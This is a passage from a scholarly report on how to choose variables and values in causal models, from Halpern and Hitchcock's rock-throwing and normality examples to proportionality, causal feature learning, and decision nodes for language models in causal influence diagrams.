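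3. No smaller part of X = x meets conditions 1 and 2. This matters when the candidate cause combines several events. It prevents "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as a cause of a fire.

### Having enough variables

For the bottle that Suzy's rock hits just before Billy's would have, the simplest model has three variables: ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws, and BS = 1 if the bottle shatters. Either rock would be enough, so

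BS = max(ST, BT).

The two throws play the same role in this equation, so the definition counts both as causes. That is reasonable if the rocks hit at the same moment, but the model can't distinguish that case from the one in which Suzy's rock hits first.

Halpern and Hitchcock add two variables: SH = 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH = 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equations become:

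- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Suzy's throw is still a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters when she throws and survives when she doesn't.

In the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if Billy throws and survives if he doesn't. But the definition also requires the bottle to shatter when BH is restored to its actual value, which is 0 because Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

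A model can identify which of two rival causes produced an effect only if it has a variable whose value depends on which one did. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this to evidence in court. If two people shot at a victim from opposite sides, the side on which the bullet entered shows whose shot was fatal.

A modeler can always add more variables, so modelers need a way to tell when a model has enough. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a sequence of models, each extending the last. If the verdict on a causal claim keeps changing along the sequence, a lawyer could fairly object to relying on, say, the seventh model. If the verdict stays the same from some model onward, that is a strong reason to accept that model as sufficient.

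Halpern and Hitchcock also conjecture that new variables change a model's verdicts only if they change the layout of its paths. The three-variable forest model has two directed paths into the fire, one from the lightning and one from the match. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire makes one path longer but leaves two paths. In the rock example, the extra variables create a third path, ST → SH → BH → BS, by which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. Halpern and Hitchcock left a precise version of the conjecture for later research.

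### Having enough values

A sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. They obey any superior officer, and if orders conflict, they obey the higher-ranking officer. Suppose each officer's variable has the value 1 for an order to march and 0 for no order. Then the model cannot represent conflicting orders, so no equation can express the rule that the major's order prevails.

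Halpern and Hitchcock add a third value, 2, for some other order, to the variables M (the major's order), S (the sergeant's order) and A (what the soldiers do). A = M unless M = 0, in which case A = S. The soldiers now march if M = 1 and S = 2, but not if M = 2 and S = 1.

The new value also shows a difference between the officers. If the major had ordered something else, the soldiers would not have marched, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. The sergeant's order still counts as a cause, because the soldiers' marching would have depended on it if the major had kept silent. A modeler who wants only the major's order to count needs another variable for whether the soldiers act on the sergeant's order, which plays the same role as BH in the rock example.

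How many values a variable needs depends on the other variables in the model. Suppose a homeowner's front door is stuck and will open only if he gives it a solid push. If the model is only about whether the door opens, a variable P with the values 1 (a solid push) and 0 (anything less) is enough. But suppose the model also includes an alarm that goes off at any push. Then P = 0 covers both a normal push, which sets off the alarm, and no push, which doesn't. No equation can give the alarm's value from P, and the intervention do(P = 0) is ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol to medium. A variable with three values, for no push, a normal push and a solid push, solves both problems.

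Philosophers have argued over whether a push and a hard push are one event under two descriptions or two events. Halpern and Hitchcock call this a pseudoproblem, because a modeler only has to find variables that describe the effects of interventions correctly. McDonald's discussion of the train and its two tracks showed that the metaphysics is harder to avoid than they suggest.

A variable's range of values can also presuppose something. The variable for Jones's death before his 80th birthday, for example, presupposes that he was born. That doesn't make it a bad variable, because a coroner who wants to know what made the difference between Jones dying that night and surviving it can take his birth as given. McDonald gives a similar example, a variable for whether a child is taller than 36 inches, which can't represent the possibility that the child doesn't exist.

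### Dating the variables

Halpern and Hitchcock's example about time involves a careless camper who plans a trip for the first weekend in June. He will go unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and start a forest fire. Let C = 1 if he goes camping.

Suppose the modeler uses a single variable F, which is 1 if there is a forest fire at some time. The camper goes only if there is no fire, so C = 1 − F. His trip causes a fire, so F = C. Substituting one equation into the other gives F = 1 − F, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The graph has a cycle and the equations have no solution, although the story is not paradoxical.

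Suppose instead that the fire variable is 0 for no fire, 1 for a fire in May and 2 for a fire in June. Then C = 0 exactly when the fire variable is 1, and the fire variable is 2 if C = 1 and 0 otherwise. These equations have a solution, in which the camper goes camping and the forest burns in June. But they still form a cycle, and they give wrong results for interventions. If someone starts a fire in June, the first equation makes C = 1, so in the model the June fire causes the earlier camping trip.

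The third option is to use two variables, F1 for a fire in May and F2 for a fire in June:

- C = 1 − F1
- F2 = C × (1 − F1)

The model has no cycle, because the arrows run from F1 to C and from both F1 and C to F2. Starting a fire in June now has no effect on the camper's plans, while starting one in May keeps him at home. Because of the factor (1 − F1), he would not start a second fire if someone made him camp in a forest that had already burned.

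If one thing affects another and is later affected by it, the model needs a separate variable for each time. This applies to a chatbot user's beliefs before and after a reply, just as it does to a forest. Even the five-variable rock model doesn't meet this requirement. Its graph has an arrow from Billy's hit to the shattering, although the earlier shattering prevents his rock from hitting an intact bottle. Halpern and Pearl also built a version with a separate shattering variable for each moment, where Suzy's throw is still a cause and Billy's is not.

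### Why equations alone can't decide

An assassin plans to poison a man's coffee but changes his mind. The man's bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the man drinks it and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause his survival, since there was no poison.

Let A = 1 if the assassin does *not* put in poison, B = 1 if the bodyguard puts in the antidote, and VS = 1 if the victim survives. The victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so

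VS = max(A, B).

This is the equation for the forest fire, with A as the lightning and B as the match, and all three variables equal 1 in both stories. Any definition of causation that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore give the same result for both. If the match is a cause of the fire under such a definition, the antidote is a cause of survival.

Halpern and Hitchcock add information about what is normal. They rank each world, meaning a complete assignment of values to the variables, and give less normal worlds higher ranks. A contingency can help show that something is a cause only if it holds in some world at least as normal as the actual one. If a man leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, under this rule the traffic is a better candidate for the cause than his failure to leave at 5:20.

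They give the coffee rank 0 if it contains neither poison nor antidote, 1 if it contains only one of them, and 2 if it contains both. This ranking doesn't quite give the verdict they want, which is that the bodyguard's antidote is not a cause. The actual coffee contains only the antidote, so it has rank 1. The contingency that makes the antidote a cause is coffee with only poison, which also has rank 1, and the rule allows contingencies that are as normal as the actual case. To get the verdict they want, the modeler has to rank poisoning as less normal than adding an antidote, which is plausible but is another choice to defend.

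The method works as intended in their hospital example. Doctor 1 is assigned to treat Billy but forgets, and Billy is still sick the next day. The hospital has 99 other doctors, and any of them could have treated him. The worlds rank as follows:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him (the actual case) | 2 |
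| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 3 |

If Doctor 1 had treated Billy, the world would have had rank 1, making it more normal than the actual world, so Doctor 1's omission is a cause of Billy's sickness. If Doctor 2 had treated him, the world would have had rank 3, making it less normal than the actual world, so Doctor 2's omission is not a cause.

Psychologists have found that several kinds of norm affect people's causal judgments, including statistical norms, moral beliefs, the rules of institutions and ideas about how a heart or a spark plug should work. In one experiment, a department allowed its assistants but not its professors to take pens from the office. People were more likely to pick out a professor's action as a cause than an assistant's. The law makes a similar distinction. A court may count a seat belt that breaks in a crash as a cause of a death if the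 belt was weaker than the legal standard, but will blame the circumstances of the crash if the belt met it.

Halpern and Hitchcock admit that ranks may give the modeler too much freedom, since anyone can defeat an unwelcome causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every contingency that would support it. They reply that research on causal judgment and the law limit which rankings a modeler can defend, though they don't expect only one to remain. Huber (2013) argues in *Structural Equations and Beyond* that the equations and the ranks are less separate than they look, and gives two constraints under which a single kind of model can represent both.

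### Adding variables without end

In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) returns to the stability of verdicts, considering only added variables that leave the old model's predictions unchanged. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if each variable in the smaller model has the same value in both models, however the smaller model's other variables are set. The five-variable rock model is a conservative extension of the three-variable one, but it changes the verdict on Billy from cause to non-cause.

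Halpern proves that such changes can go on forever. The proof starts with two variables, A and B, that have nothing to do with each other and are both 1. It then adds variables that normally have the value 1 and that matter to B only in odd circumstances:

| Model | New variable | When B is 0 | Is A = 1 a cause of B = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Never | No |
| 1 | X1 | A = 0 and X1 = 0 | Yes |
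| 2 | Y1, which copies X1 | A = 0 and X1 = Y1 = 0, or A = 1 and X1 ≠ Y1 | No |
| 3 | X2 | As in model 2, and also when A = 0 and X2 = 0 | Yes |

In model 1, A makes a difference to B under the contingency X1 = 0. That contingency fails in model 2 because, with A = 1 and X1 = 0, restoring Y1 to its actual value of 1 makes X1 and Y1 differ. B is then 0, but the definition requires it to stay at 1. Model 3 adds a new contingency, a further variable Y2 would disable it, and so on. Each model is a conservative extension of the one before, so no addition contradicts what the modeler already knew, yet the verdict on whether A causes B keeps changing.

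Every change from "no" to "yes" in this sequence relies on a new variable having an abnormal value. Halpern therefore adds normality and proves that the changes stop under two assumptions:

1. The larger model keeps the old normality comparisons between the actual world and the worlds that result from setting old variables.
2. Any world in which a new variable departs from its equation, with the background conditions as they actually are, fails to be at least as normal as the actual world.

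If a single event is not a cause in the smaller model, it can't become one in the larger model. However, an event that is a cause in the smaller model can stop being one in the larger model, as Billy's throw does.

The verdict on whether a combination of events is a cause can change one more time than the verdict on a single event. In Halpern's example, a voter's choice goes to two optical scanners, and a third device turns on only if both scanners record the vote. The candidate wins if the vote, the first scanner or the third device has the value 1. At first, the two scanner readings together are not a cause of the win, because the first reading is a cause by itself and the definition excludes unnecessary parts. One conservative addition to the model stops the first reading from being a cause by itself, so the pair becomes a cause. A second addition stops the pair from being a cause. Halpern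 proves that after a verdict changes from "yes" to "no," further conservative additions cannot change it back.

For the two lawyers, this means that if the assumptions hold, adding detail may overturn the claim that a single event was a cause, but cannot overturn the claim that it was not.

Halpern acknowledges that the second assumption is strong. It means that whatever the omitted variables actually did was normal for them. Halpern defends it by arguing that people usually leave a variable out because it had its expected value and so went unnoticed. This seems right for most of the background to an everyday event. It is less convincing in an accident investigation, where the omitted variable may represent a valve that somebody left open.

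### Serious possibilities and essential structure

The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer think that a theory of causation doesn't need defaults, because the troublesome verdicts come from models that are not apt. One of their conditions for aptness is that a model should represent only serious possibilities. McDonald writes that Hitchcock and Woodward have proposed similar conditions.

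A ranking keeps abnormal values in the model but limits their use in showing that something is a cause, while this condition excludes them from the model. If there was no serious possibility that an unassigned doctor would treat Billy, the model should have no variables for the other 99 doctors, and their omissions can't be causes. The antidote still counts as a cause under this condition. The assassin planned to use the poison and gave up the plan only at the last minute, so poisoning was a serious possibility on almost any reading and belongs in the model.

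For the antidote, Blanchard and Schaffer use another condition, which Hitchcock proposed first. It is that a model should include enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation. The three-variable coffee model omits whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. Let N = 1 if it does:

- N = min(1 − A, B)
- VS = max(A, N)

N plays the same role as Billy's hit in the rock model. If the coffee is poisoned, the victim survives only because the antidote neutralizes the poison. In the actual case the antidote neutralized nothing, so N was 0. If N is set back to 0 while the coffee is poisoned, the victim dies, so the antidote is not a cause of his survival.

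Under both repairs, the bodyguard's action is not a cause of the victim's survival. The assassin's change of heart is a cause if the model includes the neutralization variable and no ranking, but not under the ranking approach, because showing that it is a cause would require the same abnormal world, with poison and no antidote.

Halpern agrees that the neutralization variable may be the better solution in the coffee example, but he doesn't think that extra variables make normality unnecessary. In one of his examples, a Republican wins by a landslide while Jill, who usually votes Democrat, and Jack, who usually votes Republican, stay home. If many other people had switched sides, either of them could have decided the election by voting Democrat, so the definition counts both abstentions as causes. But voting Democrat would be more normal for Jill than for Jack, which makes her abstention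 the better cause. Halpern also notes that nobody has proved that added variables can always replace normality.

Essential structure is a vague requirement, and McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects that modelers can only apply it by consulting the causal intuitions it is meant to explain. She replaces it with a rule about variables that lie between two others. Suppose the model has an arrow from X to Z, and the modeler adds a variable W that depends on X and affects Z. There are two possible results:

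- W fully mediates if X drops out of Z's equation. If Suzy throws alone, her rock's hitting the bottle fully mediates between her throw and the shattering.
- W partially mediates if X stays in Z's equation alongside W. N does this in the coffee example, since VS depends on both A and N.

Modelers can leave out full mediators, and must leave out nearly all of them, since there are countless events between any cause and its effect. McDonald's rule, Evident Mediation, requires an apt model to include every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables, as long as adding it keeps the model accurate. In the rock example, the rule requires a variable for Billy's hit but not one for Suzy's, so four variables are enough. The rule also makes precise Halpern and Hitchcock's idea that only a change in the layout of the paths matters.

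The rule may seem to require too many variables, since countless things could have stopped a cue ball from sinking the 8-ball. McDonald answers that the rule applies to one new variable at a time. If nothing is near the table to block the ball, whether something blocks it doesn't depend on whether the player strikes it, so a variable for blocking would not be a mediator. The rule would require that variable if the model already had one for an obstacle.

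Another worry is that modelers can't tell whether they have missed a partial mediator. McDonald grants that in practice they will look for obvious omissions and then check the verdicts against their intuitions. This makes it hard to use the theory to correct an intuition, because its defenders can always blame a missing variable. She answers that the defenders would then have to name the variable.

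The rule doesn't settle every case. Suppose the bodyguard spills antidote into the coffee by accident. The assassin, who has orders to poison the victim but doesn't want to kill him, adds the poison only because he sees this. The antidote then saves the victim from a danger that exists only because of the antidote. Some philosophers deny that the antidote caused his survival, but it counts as a cause even when the model includes the neutralization variable. McDonald is inclined to accept this result, while accounts that use norms can avoid it.

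McDonald's rule also conflicts with Halpern's stability result. Suppose Suzy throws and shatters the bottle while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. In a model with variables only for her throw and the shattering, her throw isn't a cause, because the bottle shatters either way. McDonald's rule requires a variable for Billy's throw, which partially mediates between Suzy's throw and the shattering. Adding it makes Suzy's throw a cause, because if Billy's throw is held at 0 (he doesn't throw), the bottle shatters only if she throws.

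Halpern's theorem rules out this change from "no" to "yes." It can happen because the contingency is a world in which nobody throws, which is not abnormal. Halpern's second assumption would require this world to be less normal than the actual one, because Billy doesn't throw even though his equation says he would. So in an ordinary case of a backup cause, a modeler must give up either this assumption or the verdict that Suzy broke the bottle.

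### The realist's complaint

Halpern and Hitchcock say that their considerations "will not usually suffice to single out one choice of variables," but that they do give people grounds for defending some models and criticizing others.

A realist about actual causation thinks that whether one event caused another doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or says. McDonald sets out the realist's objections to defaults. Norms of different kinds can conflict, and a complete theory would have to specify which ones count and how to weigh them. If office rules count, whether taking a pen caused a shortage depends partly on who was allowed to take it. Halpern and Hitchcock can reply that people do judge causes this way, as the experiments found. But the experiments show what influences people's judgments, and a realist can say that norms bias those judgments or that people are judging blame.

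Realists can try to avoid relativity by considering many models at once. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, describes the usual approach, on which one event causes another if it does so in at least one apt model. The verdict then doesn't depend on which model someone uses. But this approach demands more of the criteria for aptness, because counting a single bad model as apt can create a false cause. For example, the criteria must exclude the three-variable rock model, which would make Billy's throw a cause of the shattering. If the theory instead required every apt model to agree, one bad model could hide a real cause. McDonald notes that nobody has given a complete account of aptness, and that some philosophers doubt one exists.

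## How coarse or fine a variable should be

A variable can have too few values, as in Halpern and Hitchcock's stuck door example, or too many. A modeler could record the force of the push to ten decimal places, but almost none of that detail would affect whether the door opens.

### Sophie the pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red things. She is shown a scarlet paint chip and pecks at it. The chip's being red seems a better explanation than its being scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson chip. Yablo's principle of proportionality is that a cause should include the right amount of detail for its effect.

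Woodward turned this into the condition that changes in a causal variable should correspond to changes in its effect. Let R have the values "red" and "not red," and let T have a separate value for every shade. Both count as causes of pecking by Woodward's minimal definition, since changing the chip from taupe to scarlet makes Sophie peck. But some changes in T, such as from taupe to cyan or from scarlet to crimson, don't affect whether she pecks. Every change in R does, so only R is proportional to the pecking.

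Some philosophers hold that T is not a cause at all. Woodward holds that both causal claims are true but that the one about red explains more. On either view, R is the better variable to choose.

### Too fine or too abstract

Woodward hoped proportionality would explain why the causes biologists and economists cite can explain an event better than a full physical description would. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that it can't, because Woodward allows anything with two or more values to be a variable.

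She first points out that "the scarlet chip caused the pecking" is incomplete without a stated alternative to scarlet. If the alternative is "not scarlet," the claim fails, because Sophie also pecks at crimson. If it is cyan, the variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" matches the pecking perfectly, and so does R. One can do the same for any event by describing it in as much detail as one likes and pairing it with one equally detailed situation in which the effect would not have occurred. Proportionality then gives no reason to prefer the coarser variable.

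One repair is to require that the values cover every way the effect, or its absence, could come about. This rules out the scarlet-cyan variable, which ignores green and crimson chips, but it also ranks a broader variable above R. Sophie would presumably also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. A variable with the values "red chip or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" therefore lines up with pecking and covers more possibilities than R does.

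In Franklin-Hall's example, ecologists might explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. Under the repaired standard, they should instead cite a variable that has the same value whether there are more foxes, a flood, hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapses the warrens. No ecologist would offer this as an explanation, because it gives so little information about what happened to the rabbits.

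### McDonald's reply

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, answers that the scarlet-cyan variable is not a legitimate candidate, because a variable's values should be exhaustive and a paint chip can be another color, such as beige. The variable would be exhaustive only if something restricted the possibilities, for example if the chips came from a factory that made only those two colors.

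This deals with variables that are too fine. McDonald also claims that the scarlet-cyan variable and R can never both be exhaustive for the same range of possibilities. That seems wrong, since every chip from the two-color factory is also either red or not red. But this doesn't matter, because the red chips in that factory are the scarlet ones, so the two variables differ only in their labels.

McDonald doesn't discuss the variable that lumps red chips together with food and tickling, but her treatment of a related case suggests what she could say. Socrates died after drinking hemlock, but he would also have died if he had eaten the leaves. Critics say that proportionality therefore wrongly makes "consuming hemlock" the cause instead of "drinking hemlock." McDonald replies that he could have done both, so drinking and eating belong in separate variables. If the modeler holds eating fixed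 at "no," Socrates dies if he drinks and survives if he doesn't. Red chips, food and tickling can also occur together, so they could each have their own variable.

This shows that separate variables are allowed, but not that the lumped variable is wrong. "At least one of these" and "none of these" exclude each other and cover every case, so the lumped variable meets both of McDonald's conditions. But it violates her working assumption that the values of a variable are properties of one type that one thing can have, such as the colors of a chip. She doesn't say what makes color a proper type and "things that make Sophie peck" an improper one. Franklin-Hall objected that Woodward's theory lacked a limit of this kind, so McDonald has answered only half of the objection.

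Franklin-Hall considers two ways to set such a limit. The first is to require that variables stand for natural properties, in the sense that metaphysicians such as Lewis have tried to define. She suspects that in practice this would mean copying whatever variables scientists already use. The second, proposed by the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. This would favor psychological explanations, because people can change each other's behavior more easily by talking than by adjusting neurons. Franklin-Hall objects that the right explanation would then depend on current technology, and that astrophysicists explain things nobody can manipulate. These objections matter less to a modeler who wants to know the effects of particular interventions, because that modeler has a good reason to use variables those interventions can set.

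### Stability

A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. Red chips make Sophie peck only if there is light and the nerves from her eyes are intact. Food makes her peck only under different conditions, such as when air carries its smell. The lumped variable is reliable only when all of these conditions hold, so it is less stable than R. Stability therefore seems to count against variables that are too abstract.

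Franklin-Hall shows how to get around this by attaching to each trigger the conditions it needs, so that the variable is 1 if there is a red chip and light and intact nerves, or food and moving air, and so on for every other trigger. This variable is 1 exactly when Sophie pecks. It covers every possibility, and its relation to the pecking holds in every background, but it explains almost nothing.

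Stability is still useful for comparing ordinary variables. McDonald uses it to explain why "consuming hemlock" can seem like a better description of the cause than "drinking hemlock." In her view, "consuming hemlock" applies to a wider range of situations but isn't more proportional.

### When finer detail is irrelevant

Woodward later turned to a more modest question, which is when a modeler can leave out detail without losing anything. He introduced the idea in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), where he also reformulated proportionality in response to critics. As Woodward explains in *Downward Causation and Levels*, the fine-grained variables L are irrelevant to an effect E, conditional on a coarser variable U, if:

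1. some interventions on L change E,
2. some interventions on U change E, and
3. once an intervention has fixed U, further interventions on L that are compatible with that value of U do not change E.

His example is a gas. Describing every molecule takes three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, or more than 10²⁴ numbers for the whole gas. But once the temperature is fixed, the particular arrangement of molecules that produces it makes almost no difference to the pressure. When the effect is heart disease, total cholesterol fails the third condition.

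Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the effect being explained. Temperature and pressure can't explain a gas's specific heat, which requires quantum mechanics. The overall voltage across a neuron's membrane is enough to explain the shape of its electrical pulse, but to explain how the neuron's branches behave, neuroscientists use models that divide the cell into as many as 1,000 compartments.

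Exact irrelevance is a limiting case. Woodward suggests that modelers can accept a coarse variable if irrelevance holds for almost all values, if the coarse variable explains most of what the fine ones do, or if irrelevance holds over the period that matters. Each relaxation reintroduces some ambiguity.

Woodward claims only that using the coarse variable is legitimate, not that it gives a better explanation. The reasons for using it are practical, since nobody can measure 10²⁴ numbers or compute with them. The condition doesn't exclude the lumped variable for Sophie either. Given that at least one trigger occurred, which one it was makes no difference to the pecking. Woodward suspects that an upper-level variable should also have a certain coherence, as when a heat bath affects all the molecules of a gas in a coordinated way, but says he doesn't know how to state this precisely.

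### Building variables from effects

These criteria assess variables that somebody has already proposed. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, construct variables from raw data instead, using a procedure called causal feature learning. Their main example is an image that influences some behavior. Nobody knows which features of the image matter, so they start from the pixels:

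1. For each image i, find the probability of the behavior when an experimenter shows image i and changes nothing else.
2. Put two images in the same group if this probability is the same for both.
3. Treat the groups as the values of a new variable.

In their example, an image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes the behavior more likely. The vertical bar has no effect, but a hidden factor both puts vertical bars in images and makes the behavior more likely.

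In an example with invented numbers, the behavior has a baseline probability of .1, a horizontal bar adds .4, and the hidden factor adds .3 and is present half the time. If an observer sees a vertical bar, the hidden factor must be present, but if an experimenter chooses the image, the factor is present half the time whatever the image shows, so it adds .15 on average.

| Image contains | Probability of behavior when observed | Probability when the experimenter sets the image |
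|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | .1 | .25 |
| Vertical bar only | .4 | .25 |
| Horizontal bar only | .5 | .65 |
| Both bars | .8 | .65 |

The last column has two different numbers, so the new variable has two values, which mean "no horizontal bar" and "horizontal bar." The variable doesn't depend on the horizontal bar's position, the stray pixels or the vertical bar. Someone who grouped the images by the middle column would get four values and treat the vertical bar as important.

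An experimenter can't test every image, since there are about 10³⁰ black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. Chalupka and colleagues prove that grouping images by observed probabilities almost never puts images with different effects together. The experimenter can therefore group images this way, test one from each of the four groups, and merge the groups that have the same effect.

The exceptions are exact coincidences. If the hidden factor added .4 instead of .3, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of .5. They would end up in one group, and testing an image of one kind would give the wrong answer for the other. Exact coincidences have zero probability if every distribution is equally likely. But researchers estimate these probabilities from limited data, so near coincidences, which are less rare, can mislead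 them too.

The procedure can also construct the effect variable. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), the same researchers simulated 100 neurons responding to images of bars. In half the neurons, a horizontal bar produced a pulse of joint activity and a vertical bar produced a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability .8. The images did not affect the other 50 neurons, which showed a rhythm of their own half the time. From 10,000 images and the responses, the algorithm recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response that mattered, and it left out the irrelevant neurons.

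If researchers care only about the pulse, they can use a coarser variable for whether there is a horizontal bar. A variable for whether there is a vertical bar would not work, because when there is one, the probability of a pulse is 0 or .8, depending on whether there is also a horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues note that setting the vertical bar is therefore an ambiguous manipulation in Spirtes and Scheines's sense.

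The result depends on the set of states a researcher starts with. If the set is all the colors a paint chip could have, the procedure would group them into red and not red, the answer Yablo wanted. If the set is everything that could happen to Sophie, it would put red chips, food and tickling in one group, which gives the variable Franklin-Hall objected to. So causal feature learning finds the right level of detail within a set of states that somebody has to choose.

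### Grouping by what matters to someone

Requiring exactly equal effects can give odd groups. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, show this with invented probabilities for the age at which a person dies, given an intervention on their smoking:

| | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | .026 | .25 | .698 | .026 |
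| Smokes another brand | .024 | .25 | .702 | .024 |
| Doesn't smoke | .001 | .05 | .948 | .001 |

The two kinds of smoker differ by at most .004 in any column, but causal feature learning keeps them separate because the numbers aren't identical. It also combines dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later, because those two columns are identical.

Kinney and Watson propose grouping a variable's values according to what someone wants. They assign a utility to each combination of smoking habit and age at death, then calculate the expected utility of each habit, which is about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking other brands. Their rule puts the habits with the highest expected utility in one group and all others in another, so Marlboro smokers and smokers of other brands share a value. Two ages at death share a value only if the person cares about them equally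 for every smoking habit, so early and late deaths stay separate.

The rule for causes is crude because it would also group Marlboro with a poison that killed everyone before 50, since neither is the best option. This is fine for someone who only wants to know the best option, but not for someone who may have to settle for second best. The rule also gives different variables to people with different utilities, even if they agree about every probability.

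Some evidence suggests that people choose a level of detail to suit their goals. In an experiment reported in *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026), 70 participants tried to discover hidden causal rules linking the temperature, color and weight of flasks. At each step they chose an intervention and whether to see its results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings separated more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and the share of medium choices rose from 35% to 46% over the tasks. Those who chose medium more often also reached more goals, though the correlation was weak (.24).

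Dai and colleagues then simulated learners and scored how well each one recovered the true causal graph, on a scale from 0 to 1. Learners scored .70 on new tasks if they chose the level of detail that most expanded the range of goals they could plan for. The score fell to .38 if they chose the level of detail at random, and to .51 if they chose the interventions at random. So in this setting, the level of detail mattered more than the choice of interventions.

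The best level also depended on how much data a learner could collect. When coarse readings were the most reliable, learners with 1,000 interventions still chose fine readings 91% of the time, because they could average out the noise. With only 20 interventions, they chose coarse readings 59% of the time. All of these studies used three preset levels, so the results don't show how people or algorithms would come up with levels on their own.

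### What can be measured and modeled

Scientists often choose the level of detail for reasons that have little to do with causation. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, describes a model of chronic wasting disease in mule deer. Deer move slowly through land with food and quickly through land without it, so the modelers couldn't treat the landscape as uniform, but representing every patch would have taken too much computation. They used a technique from physics to average over small-scale variation while preserving larger differences. They divided the land into 30-by-30-kilometer blocks because that was the scale of the available data. The averaging cut the time needed to simulate one year from 45 hours to 3.85 seconds and gave similar results.

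Rice calls such considerations modeling reasons, and describes the limits that available data and methods impose as a "tyranny of availability." He draws five norms from cases like this one. Modelers should choose variables that:

1. the available mathematical techniques require,
2. allow them to use techniques that have worked on similar problems,
3. connect with models of the same system at other scales,
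4. they can build from, or check against, available data, and
5. take the least computation.

He presents these as rules of thumb that other reasons can override. But he gives them a kind of priority, because they apply to nearly every model, whether or not its purpose is causal, and they limit which variables a modeler can use. Modelers can then choose from the remaining variables according to their purpose.

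Satisfying Rice's norms doesn't make a variable suitable for causal questions, though he is right that nobody can use a variable that no available method can handle. Total cholesterol is easy to measure and fits standard statistical methods, but it has no single effect on heart disease. If every available variable is ambiguous in this way, the causal question may have no precise answer yet.

Rice also warns that scientists can usually say only that a successful model's variables are the best of those they could have used, not the best possible. The deer model works well, but that is not evidence that deer or the disease respond to the landscape in 30-kilometer blocks.

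## Nodes for the AI agent and the edge of its environment

A causal influence diagram of a language model needs at least one decision node, but several things could count as the model's decision. The tests for good causal variables can help compare them. The philosophers who proposed those tests wrote about rocks, fires and brain states, so the verdicts below on tokens, weights and goals are this report's own.

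### Tokens, messages, episodes and policies

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random using those probabilities. The model then reads the text so far, including the new token, and repeats the process. A modeler could draw a decision node for:

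- each token
- each message
- the whole episode, meaning everything the model writes from the start of a task to the end
- the policy, which here is the rule that gives the probabilities of the next token for any text the model might read

Tokens pass the test of independent manipulability. Software can overwrite any token and let the model continue from there, so every combination of tokens is possible, including ones the model would almost never write. This holds even for the special token that ends a message. Normally nothing follows it, but only because the software stops there, and an engineer could make it continue, just as someone could soak the trees in the forest-fire model.

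Using a separate node for each token makes the diagram large. A 500-token reply needs 500 decision nodes and, since each token can depend on all the earlier ones, up to 124,750 arrows between them. The path criterion for instrumental control incentives covers only diagrams with a single decision, so it doesn't apply to this graph.

A message node passes too, but a graph shouldn't include both a message and its tokens as separate causes. The tokens determine the message, so nobody can change the third word and keep the message the same. Someone who drew both and held the tokens fixed would wrongly conclude that messages have no effect on users. Unlike total cholesterol, the full text of a message doesn't combine states that have different effects. A summary such as "a helpful reply" would be ambiguous, because many different texts fit that description.

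An episode node creates a loop in the graph when the user replies partway through, because the episode affects the reply and the reply affects the rest of the episode. This is the mistake in the camper story, where one variable covered fires in both May and June. An episode node works if nothing else in the causal model happens midway, as when an agent writes a program in one go and then gets a grade. Otherwise the modeler needs a separate node for each message.

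The policy avoids the loop because it is a rule for responding to any reply the user might give. The policy and the messages can also be nodes in the same graph, since overwriting one message doesn't change the rule. This holds only if "policy" means what the model would write if no one intervened. If it means a record of what the model did write, overwriting a message changes the record, so the two nodes overlap.

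| Decision node | Does it pass? | What it can't share a graph with |
|---|---|---|
| Each token | Yes | The message, as a separate cause |
| Each message | Yes | Its tokens, as separate causes |
| Whole episode | Only if nothing else in the model happens midway | Its messages, or replies that influence later messages |
| Policy | Yes, if it means what the model would write | The weights and software that determine it |

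In an influence diagram, the policy supplies the missing equation for the decision, so drawing it as another decision node invites mistakes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from earlier work on agents whose actions a human can override. The earlier diagram had an arrow from the override into a policy node. A reader could take this to mean that the agent sees the override before it acts, but it sees only the state of its surroundings. *Discovering Agents* puts policies in a separate layer of the graph.

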